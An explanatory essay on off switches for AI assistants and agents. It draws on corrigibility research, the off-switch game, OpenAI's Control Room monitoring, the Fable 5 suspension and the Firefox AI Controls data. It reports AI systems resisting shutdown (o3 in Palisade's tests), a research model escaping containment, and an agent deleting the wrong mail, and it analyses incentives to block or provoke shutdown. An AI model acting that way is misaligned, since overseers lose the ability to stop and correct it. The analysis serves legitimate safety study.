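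| Change to the example | Saving per device |
|---|---|
| None | $0.84 |
| The vendor's fix takes effect after 2 hours | $0.12 |
| Users need 4 hours to notice the problem | $0.48 |
| Only 10% of affected users press the switch | $0.14 |
| The update affects 10% of devices | $8.40 |

A vendor can reasonably argue that users gain little from their own off switch if the vendor can repair every device within minutes, but not if its fix can't reach the devices, as happened to CrowdStrike.

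Misuse of the off switch for a guard component such as Defender can easily do more harm than the switch prevents, which is the argument for tamper protection. When an assistant that summarises mail is turned off, its user usually loses some convenience until someone turns it on again.

We can check the formula against the CrowdStrike outage. Counting only the 78 minutes before the company withdrew the file, 8.5 million machines at $20 an hour gives a loss of about $221 million, less than a twentieth of the $5 billion reported for the Fortune 500 alone. The "hours until stopped" should instead run until each machine works again, which for many took far longer than 78 minutes. The $20 rate is also far too low for some machines, though it may be too high for a spare office laptop. Losing one airline check-in computer for an hour can delay hundreds of passengers.

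### Losses the model leaves out

The formula assumes that users notice a failure. EchoLeak showed no signs that users could see, so almost no one would have pressed the switch, and it would have prevented almost no damage. For silent failures, the relevant delay is the time until someone discovers the problem and tells users, which can be months.

It also assumes that damage builds up steadily, but an agent can do irreversible harm in its first minute by sending a confidential file to a stranger. Suppose each of the 100,000 affected users in the example also suffers an immediate loss of $100. The totals rise to $26 million without the switch and $17.6 million with it. The switch still saves $8.4 million, but that is now about a third of the loss instead of about half. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that containing irreversible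 harm afterwards can't replace preventing it. Requiring confirmation before the agent deletes or sends anything may protect users better than a switch, provided the requirement doesn't depend on an instruction the agent can lose.

Stopping an agent can also do damage. An agent stopped while moving a folder may leave half the files in each place, and one that has paid a bill but not recorded the payment may pay it again when it restarts. How often this happens depends on whether the agent's designers provided for safe stopping. In the example, a user who presses the switch after one hour prevents $140 of damage over the next seven hours. If stopping midway costs more than that on average, users would do better to leave the agent running until the vendor's fix arrives.

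## What does research on shutting down AI systems add?

These calculations assume that a component stops when somebody presses its switch. AI safety researchers study systems that might not stop. A system can usually achieve more of its goal by continuing to run, so it may have a reason to avoid being stopped even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites this argument against relying on a method Alan Turing mentioned in 1951, which was to keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A capable machine might have both a reason and a way to prevent that.

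Today's built-in assistants mostly don't act to prevent their own removal. Apple's models, for example, stay on a Mac because Apple keeps them there. Research on shutting down AI systems is still useful because it sets out what a dependable off switch requires and offers a way to calculate when a fallible person should have the final say.

### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, for instance by changing its goals or shutting it down. A corrigible system doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system repairs it or at least tells the programmers. Any new systems it builds are also corrigible.

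The paper treats shutdown as the simplest kind of correction. It describes an agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected score, and whose programmers have a button to stop it. The agent should stop when they press the button, and should have no reason to prevent or cause the press. It should build other agents only if they also obey the button. Apart from these requirements, it should do its normal work.

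It is hard to remove the agent's reason to prevent a press without giving it a reason to cause one. Suppose that finishing its task scores 10 points, and that the programmers will press the button with probability 50%. The agent can lower that probability to 10% or raise it to 90%, but the effort leaves only 9 points for the task. Its best choice depends on how many points the designers award for being shut down:

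| Points for being shut down | Expected score if it does nothing | If it makes a press unlikely | If it makes a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

If an agent gets 10 points for continuing its task and 0 for being shut down, it does best by preventing people from pressing the off switch. If shutdown earns 20 points, it does best by getting people to press the switch, which could be dangerous because an obvious way to do that is to cause harm. If shutdown also earns 10 points, the agent gains nothing by interfering. Researchers call this approach utility indifference. Matching the two scores is difficult when the value of continuing changes with every task, and an indifferent agent has no reason to repair a broken off switch. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

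They also advise against merely penalising an agent for deception or for blocking the button. If the agent still has reasons to do these things, a clever one might find a method that the penalties don't cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element.

Ordinary software avoids the problem because its off switch works from outside the program. When Summer Yue killed OpenClaw's processes on her Mac mini, the agent's goals made no difference. Soares and colleagues write that a simple agent is easy to stop with a button, but that the difficulty begins once an agent is capable enough to consider interfering. On a PC, the agent would also need sufficient rights to interfere. An assistant with administrator rights could change the setting that disables it, perhaps because of a planted instruction, so the wide access that makes an agent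 useful can also make its off switch less reliable.

Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposes reversing the agent's incentive by giving it the goal of being shut down. If it worked out how to escape human control, it would shut down rather than harm anyone, which would also alert researchers to the dangerous ability. An obvious objection is that such an AI has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down (see the table's second row), but Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious.

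Experiments with real models have given mixed results. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model failed to comply with shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous because they also told the model to finish its task. In their own version, the failures disappeared once the instructions said that shutdown took priority. In Palisade's later tests, clearer wording reduced the failures but did not eliminate them in every model.

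### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approached shutdown by making the machine uncertain about what people want. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know whether a particular action would help her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to her by proposing the action and waiting for her to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the user always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. A robot that chooses the best expected result for her therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, because her decision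 gives it information it lacks.

People make mistakes, however. In this example each mistake costs 10 points, whether she stops a good action or allows a bad one. If she errs with probability e, then:

value of deferring = 6 − 10e

Deferring beats acting at once only when e is below 0.4.

| Person at the switch | Error rate (e) | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Always judges rightly | 0 | 6 |
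| Is wrong one time in ten | 0.1 | 5 |
| Is wrong one time in four | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Never presses the switch | 0.4 | 2 |
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always presses the switch | 0.6 | 0 |

Someone who never presses the switch gets the same result as a robot acting alone, and is wrong the 40% of the time that the action is bad. To do better, she has to know something about the particular action beyond the general odds.

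The paper proves more generally that if the person is rational, the robot never does worse by deferring, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be good or bad. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. A robot 99% sure that its action is good expects 9.8 from acting and 9.9 from deferring to a perfect judge, so it will act alone if the person judges wrongly more than 1% of the time.

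Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the probability that she allows an action worth U is:

probability of allowing = 1 / (1 + exp(−U / β))

β measures how unreliable she is. If β is 5, she errs about 12% of the time when 10 points are at stake, and 45% of the time when only 1 point is. This may be realistic for a choice whose consequences she can see. It is less realistic for software that runs in the background, since the employees exposed to EchoLeak could not have known that a serious leak was possible. A fixed error rate is safer for such cases. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might hold, and found that its best choice depends on only five statistics.

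### When the user knows little about the component

A vendor may argue that most users don't understand what they would be turning off. The game supports this argument less than it may seem to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. They write that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, but they attribute this to the toddler's limited reasoning. An adult who doesn't know what a system service does usually lacks information, which the vendor can supply. If a settings page said that a service indexes the owner's documents and sends some of them to a server, many people could decide sensibly whether they wanted it. A vendor that explains little is partly responsible for the error rate it complains about.

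The result also depends on who estimates the probability that the action is good. The 0.6 in the example would probably come from the vendor, and vendors tend to be optimistic about their products. If the true probability is 0.5, acting at once is worth nothing on average, and anyone who judges the action correctly more than half the time should have the off switch.

The original game also allows only one decision, whereas a person who wrongly turns off an assistant can turn it back on. Suppose that she now loses 2 points instead of 10 when she stops a good action, because she is without the assistant only for an afternoon, and that she misjudges good and bad actions at the same rate, e. Deferring to her is then worth 6 − 5.2e, which is better than acting at once if e is below about 0.77. Even if she decides by flipping a coin, deferring is worth 3.4, compared with 2 for an agent that acts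 alone. A user who knows very little about an assistant can therefore still benefit from being able to stop it, provided that a mistaken stop does little harm and is easy to reverse.

This favours the vendor when the component protects the computer. If stopping a good action loses 30 points, because malware gets in while the antivirus is off, deferring is worth 6 − 22e and the limit falls to about 0.18. By this reasoning, Microsoft's tamper protection makes sense, because it protects Defender's off switch without removing it.

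### Objections to the game

The robot in the game defers because its uncertainty is accurate, but its programmers may specify that uncertainty incorrectly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that errors in specifying what the robot should value can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. Using the numbers above, suppose the robot believes its action is good with probability 0.99 when the true figure is 0.6, and the person errs one time in ten. The robot expects 9.8 from acting and 8.9 from deferring, so it acts, although acting is actually worth 2 and deferring is worth 5. A mistake by the programmers can therefore remove the robot's reason to accept shutdown when people most need to be able to switch it off.

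Soares and colleagues had made a similar objection the year before the game appeared. They imagined a system told to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction. Its programmers expect to correct it by saying they are dissatisfied. Because the system is uncertain about what satisfies people, it has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. But if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, it would resist, because it is certain that satisfaction is what counts. Carey proposes making shutdown depend on as few assumptions as possible, for example on one small module that programmers can verify, rather than on the robot's entire model of human preferences. An off switch in the operating system follows the same principle.

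A different difficulty arises when an AI has information that the person it is helping lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that, even if the person is perfectly rational, the AI may then do best by sometimes not deferring to them. Suppose an assistant has correctly identified 3,000 files as duplicates and is about to delete them. The owner sees only that it is about to delete 3,000 files, and sensibly stops it. She would be better off if it went ahead without asking, but she can't tell from what she sees whether it is right about the duplicates. Showing her the list of duplicates is a better remedy, because it makes her less likely to make a mistake and leaves the decision with her.

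Deferring to people can also make an AI system less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who builds a robot for customers with varied tastes. If the designer makes the robot less confident about those tastes than the evidence warrants, it becomes more likely to accept correction but less useful, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. This is a good reason for a vendor not to make an agent ask permission at every step, but it does little to justify omitting an off switch, because the agent can work at full speed until somebody presses it.

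### How developers stop their own systems

Developers need to stop models during research as well as after release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains the company's wider precautions from training to public release.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains the mechanism. A research job has to request each new piece of output from the model. Other AI models monitor the job, and if they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the system checks its authorisation and refuses. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the system caches earlier authorisations, and OpenAI is trying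 to eliminate this delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the system refuses every request until Control Room is restored.

The 35-second figure applies to research. Phoenix reports that OpenAI has separate tools to withdraw models from customers, so we can't infer from the figure how quickly the company could stop ChatGPT.

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show why a developer needs to be able to stop its models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed, during limited internal use, in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring, and gave users more control before letting some of them resume. In September, a research model got out of a restricted training environment, and according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training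 after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed. OpenAI owned the computers and employed the experts but still could not rely on its kill switch, which is a good reason to test such controls regularly.

The largest known shutdown of released models happened on a government's orders. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

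The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company objected to using these findings as grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

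The restrictions on Fable 5 ended on 30 June and the model returned the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Info-Tech's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that tests by Anthropic, the government and Amazon found that the jailbreak was not unique to Fable 5. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those services to restore it, and Mythos 5 remained limited to about 100 approved American organisations.

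### How far the parallel goes

User off switches and developer shutdown both exist because builders can't foresee every error. OpenAI's tests missed the failures of its long-running model, much as CrowdStrike's tests missed its faulty rule. Both times, someone needed a way to stop the software before anyone fully understood what was wrong. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more neutral aim than specifying all human values, because it requires only that a system remain open to correction if it goes wrong. A user off switch has a similar advantage, because a user can decide that an assistant should stop without specifying exactly how it should behave.

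Shutdowns by developers and by users differ most clearly in how many people they affect. A developer can stop a model for hundreds of millions of people with one decision, which is valuable in an emergency but very harmful if the decision is wrong. Fable 5's users lost it for more than two weeks, whether or not the jailbreak affected them. A person who turns off an assistant on her own laptop usually bears the consequences herself and can reverse the decision. She should therefore need much less evidence than a developer or a government does, and for an ordinary assistant she shouldn't have to give a reason.

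Developers and users also notice different failures. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak, which its users couldn't see. Yue could tell that OpenClaw was deleting the wrong mail, but a developer watching from a data centre might have seen only an agent tidying an inbox, with no way to tell that Yue objected. In terms of the game, developers are likely to make fewer errors about hidden faults, while users are likely to make fewer about whether the software is doing what they want.

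The government's role in June complicates the question of who decides, because Anthropic operated the switch but disagreed with the order to use it. Both Anthropic and Rozenshtein want such decisions to follow a defined legal process. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that by October the administration had still not published its framework for advanced models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. People who depend on a model have little say in such a process. A user off switch doesn't give them more say, because it can stop a component but can't keep one running after the developer withdraws it.

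A developer may be unable to shut down copies of its model that run on other people's machines. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses that control if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy. A vendor can send an update that disables a model stored on laptops and phones, but the update won't reach devices that are offline. The owner of a device can stop her own copy without a connection, but she can't stop the copies on other people's devices.

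The parallel with shutdown research does not support letting users disable every safeguard. The off-switch game assumes that the person at the switch is the one whose interests count. When a cheater turns off anti-cheat software, the decision reflects the cheater's interests but not those of the other players. Someone who uses an AI model to attack computers will not turn it off, so a user's control can't replace the developer's. A Mac owner's inability to remove Apple's models also doesn't mean that humans have lost control of AI in the sense that worries safety researchers, because Apple can still stop the models.

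The parallel is more useful as a standard for vendors. Soares and colleagues worry about an agent that resists correction because correction interferes with its goal, and a company can have the same motive, as the suppliers of Sony BMG's copy protection did. The requirements for a corrigible agent are easy to apply to such a company. It shouldn't obstruct or mislead a customer who wants to turn a component off. If the switch stops working, the company should repair it or tell the customer. And just as a corrigible agent builds only successors that obey the shutdown button, a new version of the software should keep the setting the customer chose in the old one, which the upgrade to iOS 27 reportedly failed to do.

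## Who should hold the switch, and when may it be withheld?

The customer who chooses a setting is often not the only person it affects. Families share tablets, and employees work on laptops they don't own. In the off-switch game, a person makes the final decision because she has information the machine lacks. Arguments from autonomy let a person decide even when she is wrong, but not all of them give the decision to the same person.

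### Ownership, consent and leaving

The owner of a laptop paid for its processor and disk, so she may decide what runs on them without having to show that a component is harmful. This argument explains the anger over Apple's models better than any argument about risk, since even an idle model takes up disk space that someone bought. But owning a laptop gives her no rights over other people's computers, including the Google servers that generate AI Overviews, the chatbot-written answers above Google's search results. Google doesn't let people turn these off entirely, according to Consumer Reports. By the same argument, the employer should hold the switch on a work laptop.

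If control of the switch depends on consent rather than ownership, the person whose information or name the AI uses has a claim to it. An assistant may read her documents, and an agent acts in her name. Someone who lets an accountant write to the tax office for her can end the arrangement when she likes, and she should be able to withdraw her consent to an agent as easily. An employee therefore has a claim even if her employer owns the computer. The argument doesn't require removing the model, though, because a dormant model doesn't observe anyone. It also doesn't help the friends whose letters the assistant reads, since a switch on her laptop gives them no say.

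Vendors can answer both arguments by pointing out that dissatisfied customers are free to leave. In a Mozilla forum, for example, several people announced that they were giving up the Firefox browser for LibreWolf because of AI. This answer is good when leaving is easy, but poor for a Mac owner who would have to replace the operating system, and worse for an employee who would have to resign.

Vendors also face pressure because users can leave. After Google rebuilt its search around AI in 2026, weekly US installs of the rival search engine DuckDuckGo rose by 30%, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's search lead unveils a Bing 'kill switch' for Copilot AI answers*. Within weeks, Microsoft released a browser extension that turns off the AI answers in its own search engine, Bing. The rise in installs doesn't show how many people stayed with DuckDuckGo, but Microsoft evidently saw a chance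 to win customers.

The remaining argument is that an off switch has value even for someone who never uses it. She may want it later, if the component gains new powers or her circumstances change. She may also be more willing to try an agent if she knows she can get rid of it. Firefox is one of the few cases where this argument can be tested against figures.

### Firefox's rarely used switch

Mozilla built its switch after a backlash. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), writes that he misjudged how users would react when he talked in interviews about bringing AI into Firefox, and then sped up work on a way to turn it all off.

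The result, AI Controls, arrived on 24 February 2026 with version 148 of the desktop browser. A single setting, "Block AI enhancements", blocks Firefox's current and future generative AI features, along with the pop-ups that promote them. Users can still make exceptions for individual features, such as translation. Mozilla promises in *AI controls are coming to Firefox* (2026) that these choices will stay in place across updates. According to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*, blocking a feature that runs on the computer also deletes any model it has downloaded.

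The switch doesn't affect older kinds of machine learning that rank or classify things, and it can't stop a browser extension from using an outside AI service. It still does much more than the official controls in macOS 27.

Enzor-DeMeo writes that "almost nobody used it." In the months after the launch, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features. Users were more likely to turn off features that felt like generative AI, while most people found translation useful. The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* puts Firefox's audience at around 200 million people a month. If the percentages apply to all of them, about 2 million people turned AI off completely and another 6 million turned off particular features.

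A loud minority may have demanded a switch that hardly anyone wanted. The Next Web suggests that most people who asked for it either didn't follow through or found some features worth keeping. A vendor could reasonably take this possibility seriously when deciding how to spend its engineers' time.

Enzor-DeMeo draws the opposite conclusion, that people care most about having a way out. He warns against reading the figures as affection for AI, and cites a Pew survey in which 59% of US adults were not confident that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. He has a commercial interest in this reading, since Firefox has just over 2% of the browser market and competes by offering control. The figures are also consistent with his reading but don't confirm it. To find out whether the switch reassured anyone, Mozilla would have to compare its users with similar people who had no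 switch.

There is better evidence that a switch holds the vendor accountable. Mozilla learned which features people disliked because they could turn each one off separately. A company that offers no switch doesn't learn this, and may take silence for approval. If only 1% of users turn everything off, a vendor loses very little of its audience by offering the switch, which also weakens one of the vendors' objections. The vendor still has to pay for testing and support.

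### Why 1% is hard to interpret

The Next Web says that the remaining users "left everything on", but most of them may have had little running. In *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*, Firefox product manager stef explains that each feature starts as "Available", meaning people can see it but have to opt in before it runs or downloads anything. Someone who ignores the features already has most of what the switch offers. The same person would have more reason to look for a switch if the vendor turned its AI on automatically, as Apple did, so we can't use the Firefox figure to estimate how many Mac owners would turn off Apple Intelligence.

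Research on defaults also suggests caution about inferring what people want from the settings they keep. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When the form started from "not a donor", 42% chose to donate, and when it started from "donor", 82% remained donors. The question was the same, so the starting point shaped many of the answers. Dash (2025), in *wanting not to want ai*, recalls that millions of people once used Internet Explorer, which was buggy and insecure, because it came with their computers. Their use of it therefore didn't show that they liked it.

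The design of the screen matters as well. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, found that mildly manipulative screens more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service, and aggressive ones almost quadrupled it. Firefox's test version showed a confirmation message when someone tried to block AI. One tester called it a "scare screen" and objected that blocking destroys nothing. Another wanted the warning to appear when a person turns AI on. Mozilla's message is mild by industry standards, but it adds a step only when someone blocks AI.

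Microsoft's switch for turning off AI answers in Bing is an extension that also changes the browser's default search behaviour, according to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Lets Bing Users Turn Off Copilot AI Answers* (2026). People who want fewer AI answers but prefer another search engine may well decline to install it, and a count of installations would not include them.

A simple calculation shows how little the 1% settles:

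share who press = share who want AI off × share of those who know about the switch × share of those who bother

If 10% of users want no AI, 40% of them know about the switch, and 25% of those use it, then 1% of all users switch AI off. If only 2% want no AI, but 70% of them know about the switch and 70% of those use it, the result is also about 1%. These figures are invented, but both sets are plausible, and the share of users who want no AI is five times as large in the first as in the second.

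The result also depends on who uses Firefox. Some of the people most opposed to AI had already left, so they weren't counted. But people who choose a browser with 2% of the market probably care more about such settings than most Chrome users do.

Finally, the figure comes from ordinary months, so it doesn't show how many people would use a switch during an incident, such as an assistant deleting their mail while news reports explained how to stop it.

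### Shared, employer-owned and children's devices

In a household with one computer, a single switch that turns off an AI agent for the whole machine forces everyone to accept one person's choice. Separate switches for each account avoid most of these conflicts, because one person can keep the agent out of her files while her brother uses it on his. The accounts share one copy of the model, so the decision to delete it has to stay with whoever administers the computer.

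Employers can already impose their choice on employees. *Mozilla Firefox*, a German guide for Windows administrators, contains a script that sets Firefox's AI features to "blocked" and locks the settings so that employees can't change them. Employers have good reasons to do this, because they own the laptops and are responsible for the customer data on them.

An employee whose company blocks an AI assistant loses a convenience, but one whose company makes an agent compulsory has to work alongside software that reads her messages and may send others under her name. The employer can fairly decide that an agent will process the company's invoices. It has a much weaker claim to have the agent write to her colleagues in her name, and she should at least be able to stop that. She must also be able to find out that the agent is there.

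Parents usually own and administer a child's device, and a young child can't judge what a fraud filter is for, so it makes sense for the parent to control that filter. But stopping an agent mid-task does little harm if the family can start it again, so a child could have a stop button while only the parent can restart the agent or change its safeguards. This arrangement fits a seven-year-old better than a sixteen-year-old. A teenager has a growing claim to refuse an assistant that reads private messages, even when a parent bought the phone, and no particular age determines when that claim should prevail.

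### People who depend on an assistant

A blind person's assistant needs protection from being switched off by other people, as well as from malware. The switch should belong to her account, so that an administrator tidying up the computer can't disable the assistant without her knowledge. This could easily happen with the German script, which locks features including translation and the tool that suggests image descriptions for PDFs. An administrator who ran it unchanged to keep chatbots away from company data would also remove a tool that helps staff make documents accessible to blind colleagues.

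According to stef, Mozilla deliberately kept Firefox's individual AI settings available after a user blocks everything, because someone might reject AI in general and still need one feature. Some testers disliked this and wanted the general switch to grey out the individual ones, so that they could be certain AI was off. Both requests are reasonable, and Mozilla could satisfy the second group by showing plainly whether any exceptions to the block are active.

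Dependence also complicates a user's choice to switch a component off. A blind person who uses an assistant to operate the settings may be unable to turn it back on after turning it off, so she needs another way to restart it, such as a key combination. People who depend on a component need to be sure they can keep it, but that does not justify preventing others from turning it off on their own devices.

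### What drivers may switch off

Cars already contain components that protect people other than the driver. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) makes several electronic systems compulsory in new vehicles and specifies how much control the driver has over each.

| System | Can the driver switch it off? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Speed assistance, which warns a driver who exceeds the limit | Yes | Comes back on at the next start; must not prevent the driver from going faster |
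| Emergency braking and emergency lane-keeping (cars and vans) | Only one at a time, by a sequence of actions | Come back on at the next start; the driver can override them |
| Event data recorder, which stores data about a crash | No | Records only around a collision; must not identify the vehicle or its owner |

Speeding endangers other people, yet speed assistance is easier to switch off than emergency braking. The preamble to the regulation, in a copy published by Lexaris, partly explains why by noting that drivers may receive false warnings because of bad weather or conflicting road markings. The case for keeping a system on is weaker when it is often wrong, even if its purpose is to protect others. Speed assistance also only advises the driver, whereas emergency braking can prevent a collision by itself.

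Requiring a sequence of actions prevents a driver from disabling automatic braking by brushing against a button. Because each system is switched off separately, a driver annoyed by lane-keeping can turn it off without losing emergency braking. The rules also require an easy way to silence the warning sounds without turning off anything else. Many people who want a safety system off probably just want it to be quiet, and the same may be true of people who want to disable an assistant that keeps interrupting.

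Turning back on at the next start suits a guard component, partly because the next driver may not know what the last one turned off. It would be a bad rule for an AI assistant, because an owner who didn't want the assistant would have to turn it off again after every start.

The recorder is the only system in the table with no off switch. It takes no action while the car is moving. Its data must be anonymous and protected against misuse, and national authorities may receive it only for accident research and analysis. The European Union also forbids the recorder to store the last four digits of the vehicle identification number. An AI agent that reads its user's mail and sends messages is nearly the opposite, so a vendor who cites the recorder as a precedent should have to accept similar limits.

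Lawmakers wrote these rules in public and applied them to every manufacturer. A software vendor that decides which of its own components a customer can't turn off is judging its own product.

### The cutout switches on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had an off switch for a dangerous automated system, but its pilots didn't know the system existed. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail. It relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air.

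In October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019) reports that the captain and first officer didn't understand what was happening, because Boeing hadn't told airlines or pilots about it. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, helped them find the pair of cutout switches that stopped electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. Afterwards, the captain reported several warnings but not the use of the switches.

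The next day, the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The pilots never used the cutout switches, and all 189 people on board died.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, which accused Boeing of concealing MCAS from pilots. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that the committee's Republicans called the report partisan. But HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reported that Indonesia's investigators also found no information about MCAS in the flight manual or crew training. Secrecy was not the only cause, since the Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors,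 including the missing log entry. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, relays an investigator's view that the crash would not have happened without all nine.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction of MCAS as a familiar fault, a runaway stabilizer, and respond within four seconds. The committee found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". A failed sensor also sets off many other warnings that a runaway stabilizer doesn't. On earlier 737s, HeraldNet reports, a pilot's natural reaction of pulling back the control column switched off key automatic features, but that habit no longer helped with MCAS.

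By March 2019, Boeing had told pilots to use the cutout switches against MCAS, and the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently did so. Baker and Gates (2019), in *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit*, found that either switch on the MAX also disabled the thumb buttons pilots normally use to adjust the stabilizer, whereas on the previous model one of the two switches could turn off only the automatic control. The crew had to turn a wheel by hand instead, and probably couldn't because of the force on the tail. They seem to have switched the power back on, which also restarted MCAS, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

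Peter Lemme, a former Boeing engineer, told Baker and Gates that the old switches would have saved the aircraft. Boeing replied that its procedure had always called for flipping both switches, so the change matched what pilots already did. Doug Moss, an aviation consultant, defended simple switches because a pilot who is pulling on the controls with all his strength can't troubleshoot carefully. Lemme's and Moss's points are compatible, and the cutout should have been simple to operate while leaving the pilots their thumb buttons.

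A laptop user is rarely in such danger, but she can face the same difficulties. If she first hears of a component when it malfunctions, she has to identify it before she can stop it. If the switch also turns off something she needs, as Gmail's "Smart Features" setting does with the spelling checker, she is likely to turn everything back on. Calling a component a safety system also doesn't show that users can do without a switch. Baker and Gates describe MCAS that way, and the pilots still needed to be able to stop it.

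### Switching off the agent or its safeguards

People who ask for control over an AI agent may want to stop it, which reduces what the software can do. Or they may want to keep it running but remove the filter that blocks certain requests, or the pause before it sends a message, so that it can do more.

A vendor may have good reason to stop users from disabling the filter while the agent works, since an unfiltered agent could send fraudulent mail to strangers. That does not justify stopping users from turning off the agent itself, because a stopped agent needs no filter. Vendors sometimes ignore this distinction by citing "safety" for both restrictions, and critics can ignore it by treating every locked safeguard as an attack on ownership.

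Some safeguards protect only the user. For example, an agent might ask for confirmation before it deletes a file, and a person with good backups might find this tiresome. She should be able to turn off these requests, perhaps by a deliberate sequence like the one for emergency braking, because she will bear the loss if a deletion goes wrong. On a shared computer, she should be able to turn them off only for her own files.

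Safeguards can also malfunction. A filter might stop a doctor from dictating an ordinary letter about drug doses. She can turn off the agent and write the letter another way, but this is a poor remedy if she relies on the agent every day. She has a good claim to an appeal, a correction or a version meant for clinics, but that doesn't give every user a right to remove the filter.

### Four positions

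Mozilla comes closest to saying that users should always have the switch, at least in a browser. "The most important AI feature may be the ability to turn it off," Enzor-DeMeo writes, and Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox* adds that opting out shouldn't require searching through several settings pages. Some Firefox users go further and want AI off until they ask for it. The best argument for this position is that a rule without exceptions gives vendors nothing to reinterpret. If guards were exempt, Sony BMG could have claimed that its hidden software was one because it protected recordings from copying. On cheating, supporters can point to Riot, which lets players uninstall its anti-cheat software but not play without it. The position is weakest where a service is too important to lose, or where turning off a component could harm others and no service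 could prevent that by refusing access.

A second position would let users disable everything except guard components. The European rules for cars resemble this, although they keep only the recorder permanently on and let drivers switch off even emergency braking. The best argument for this position is that personal autonomy does not include a right to expose other people to fraud or injury. However, it is hard to decide what counts as a guard, since vendors could bundle a small security function with every assistant. The exception works only if someone other than the vendor can check whether a component is a guard.

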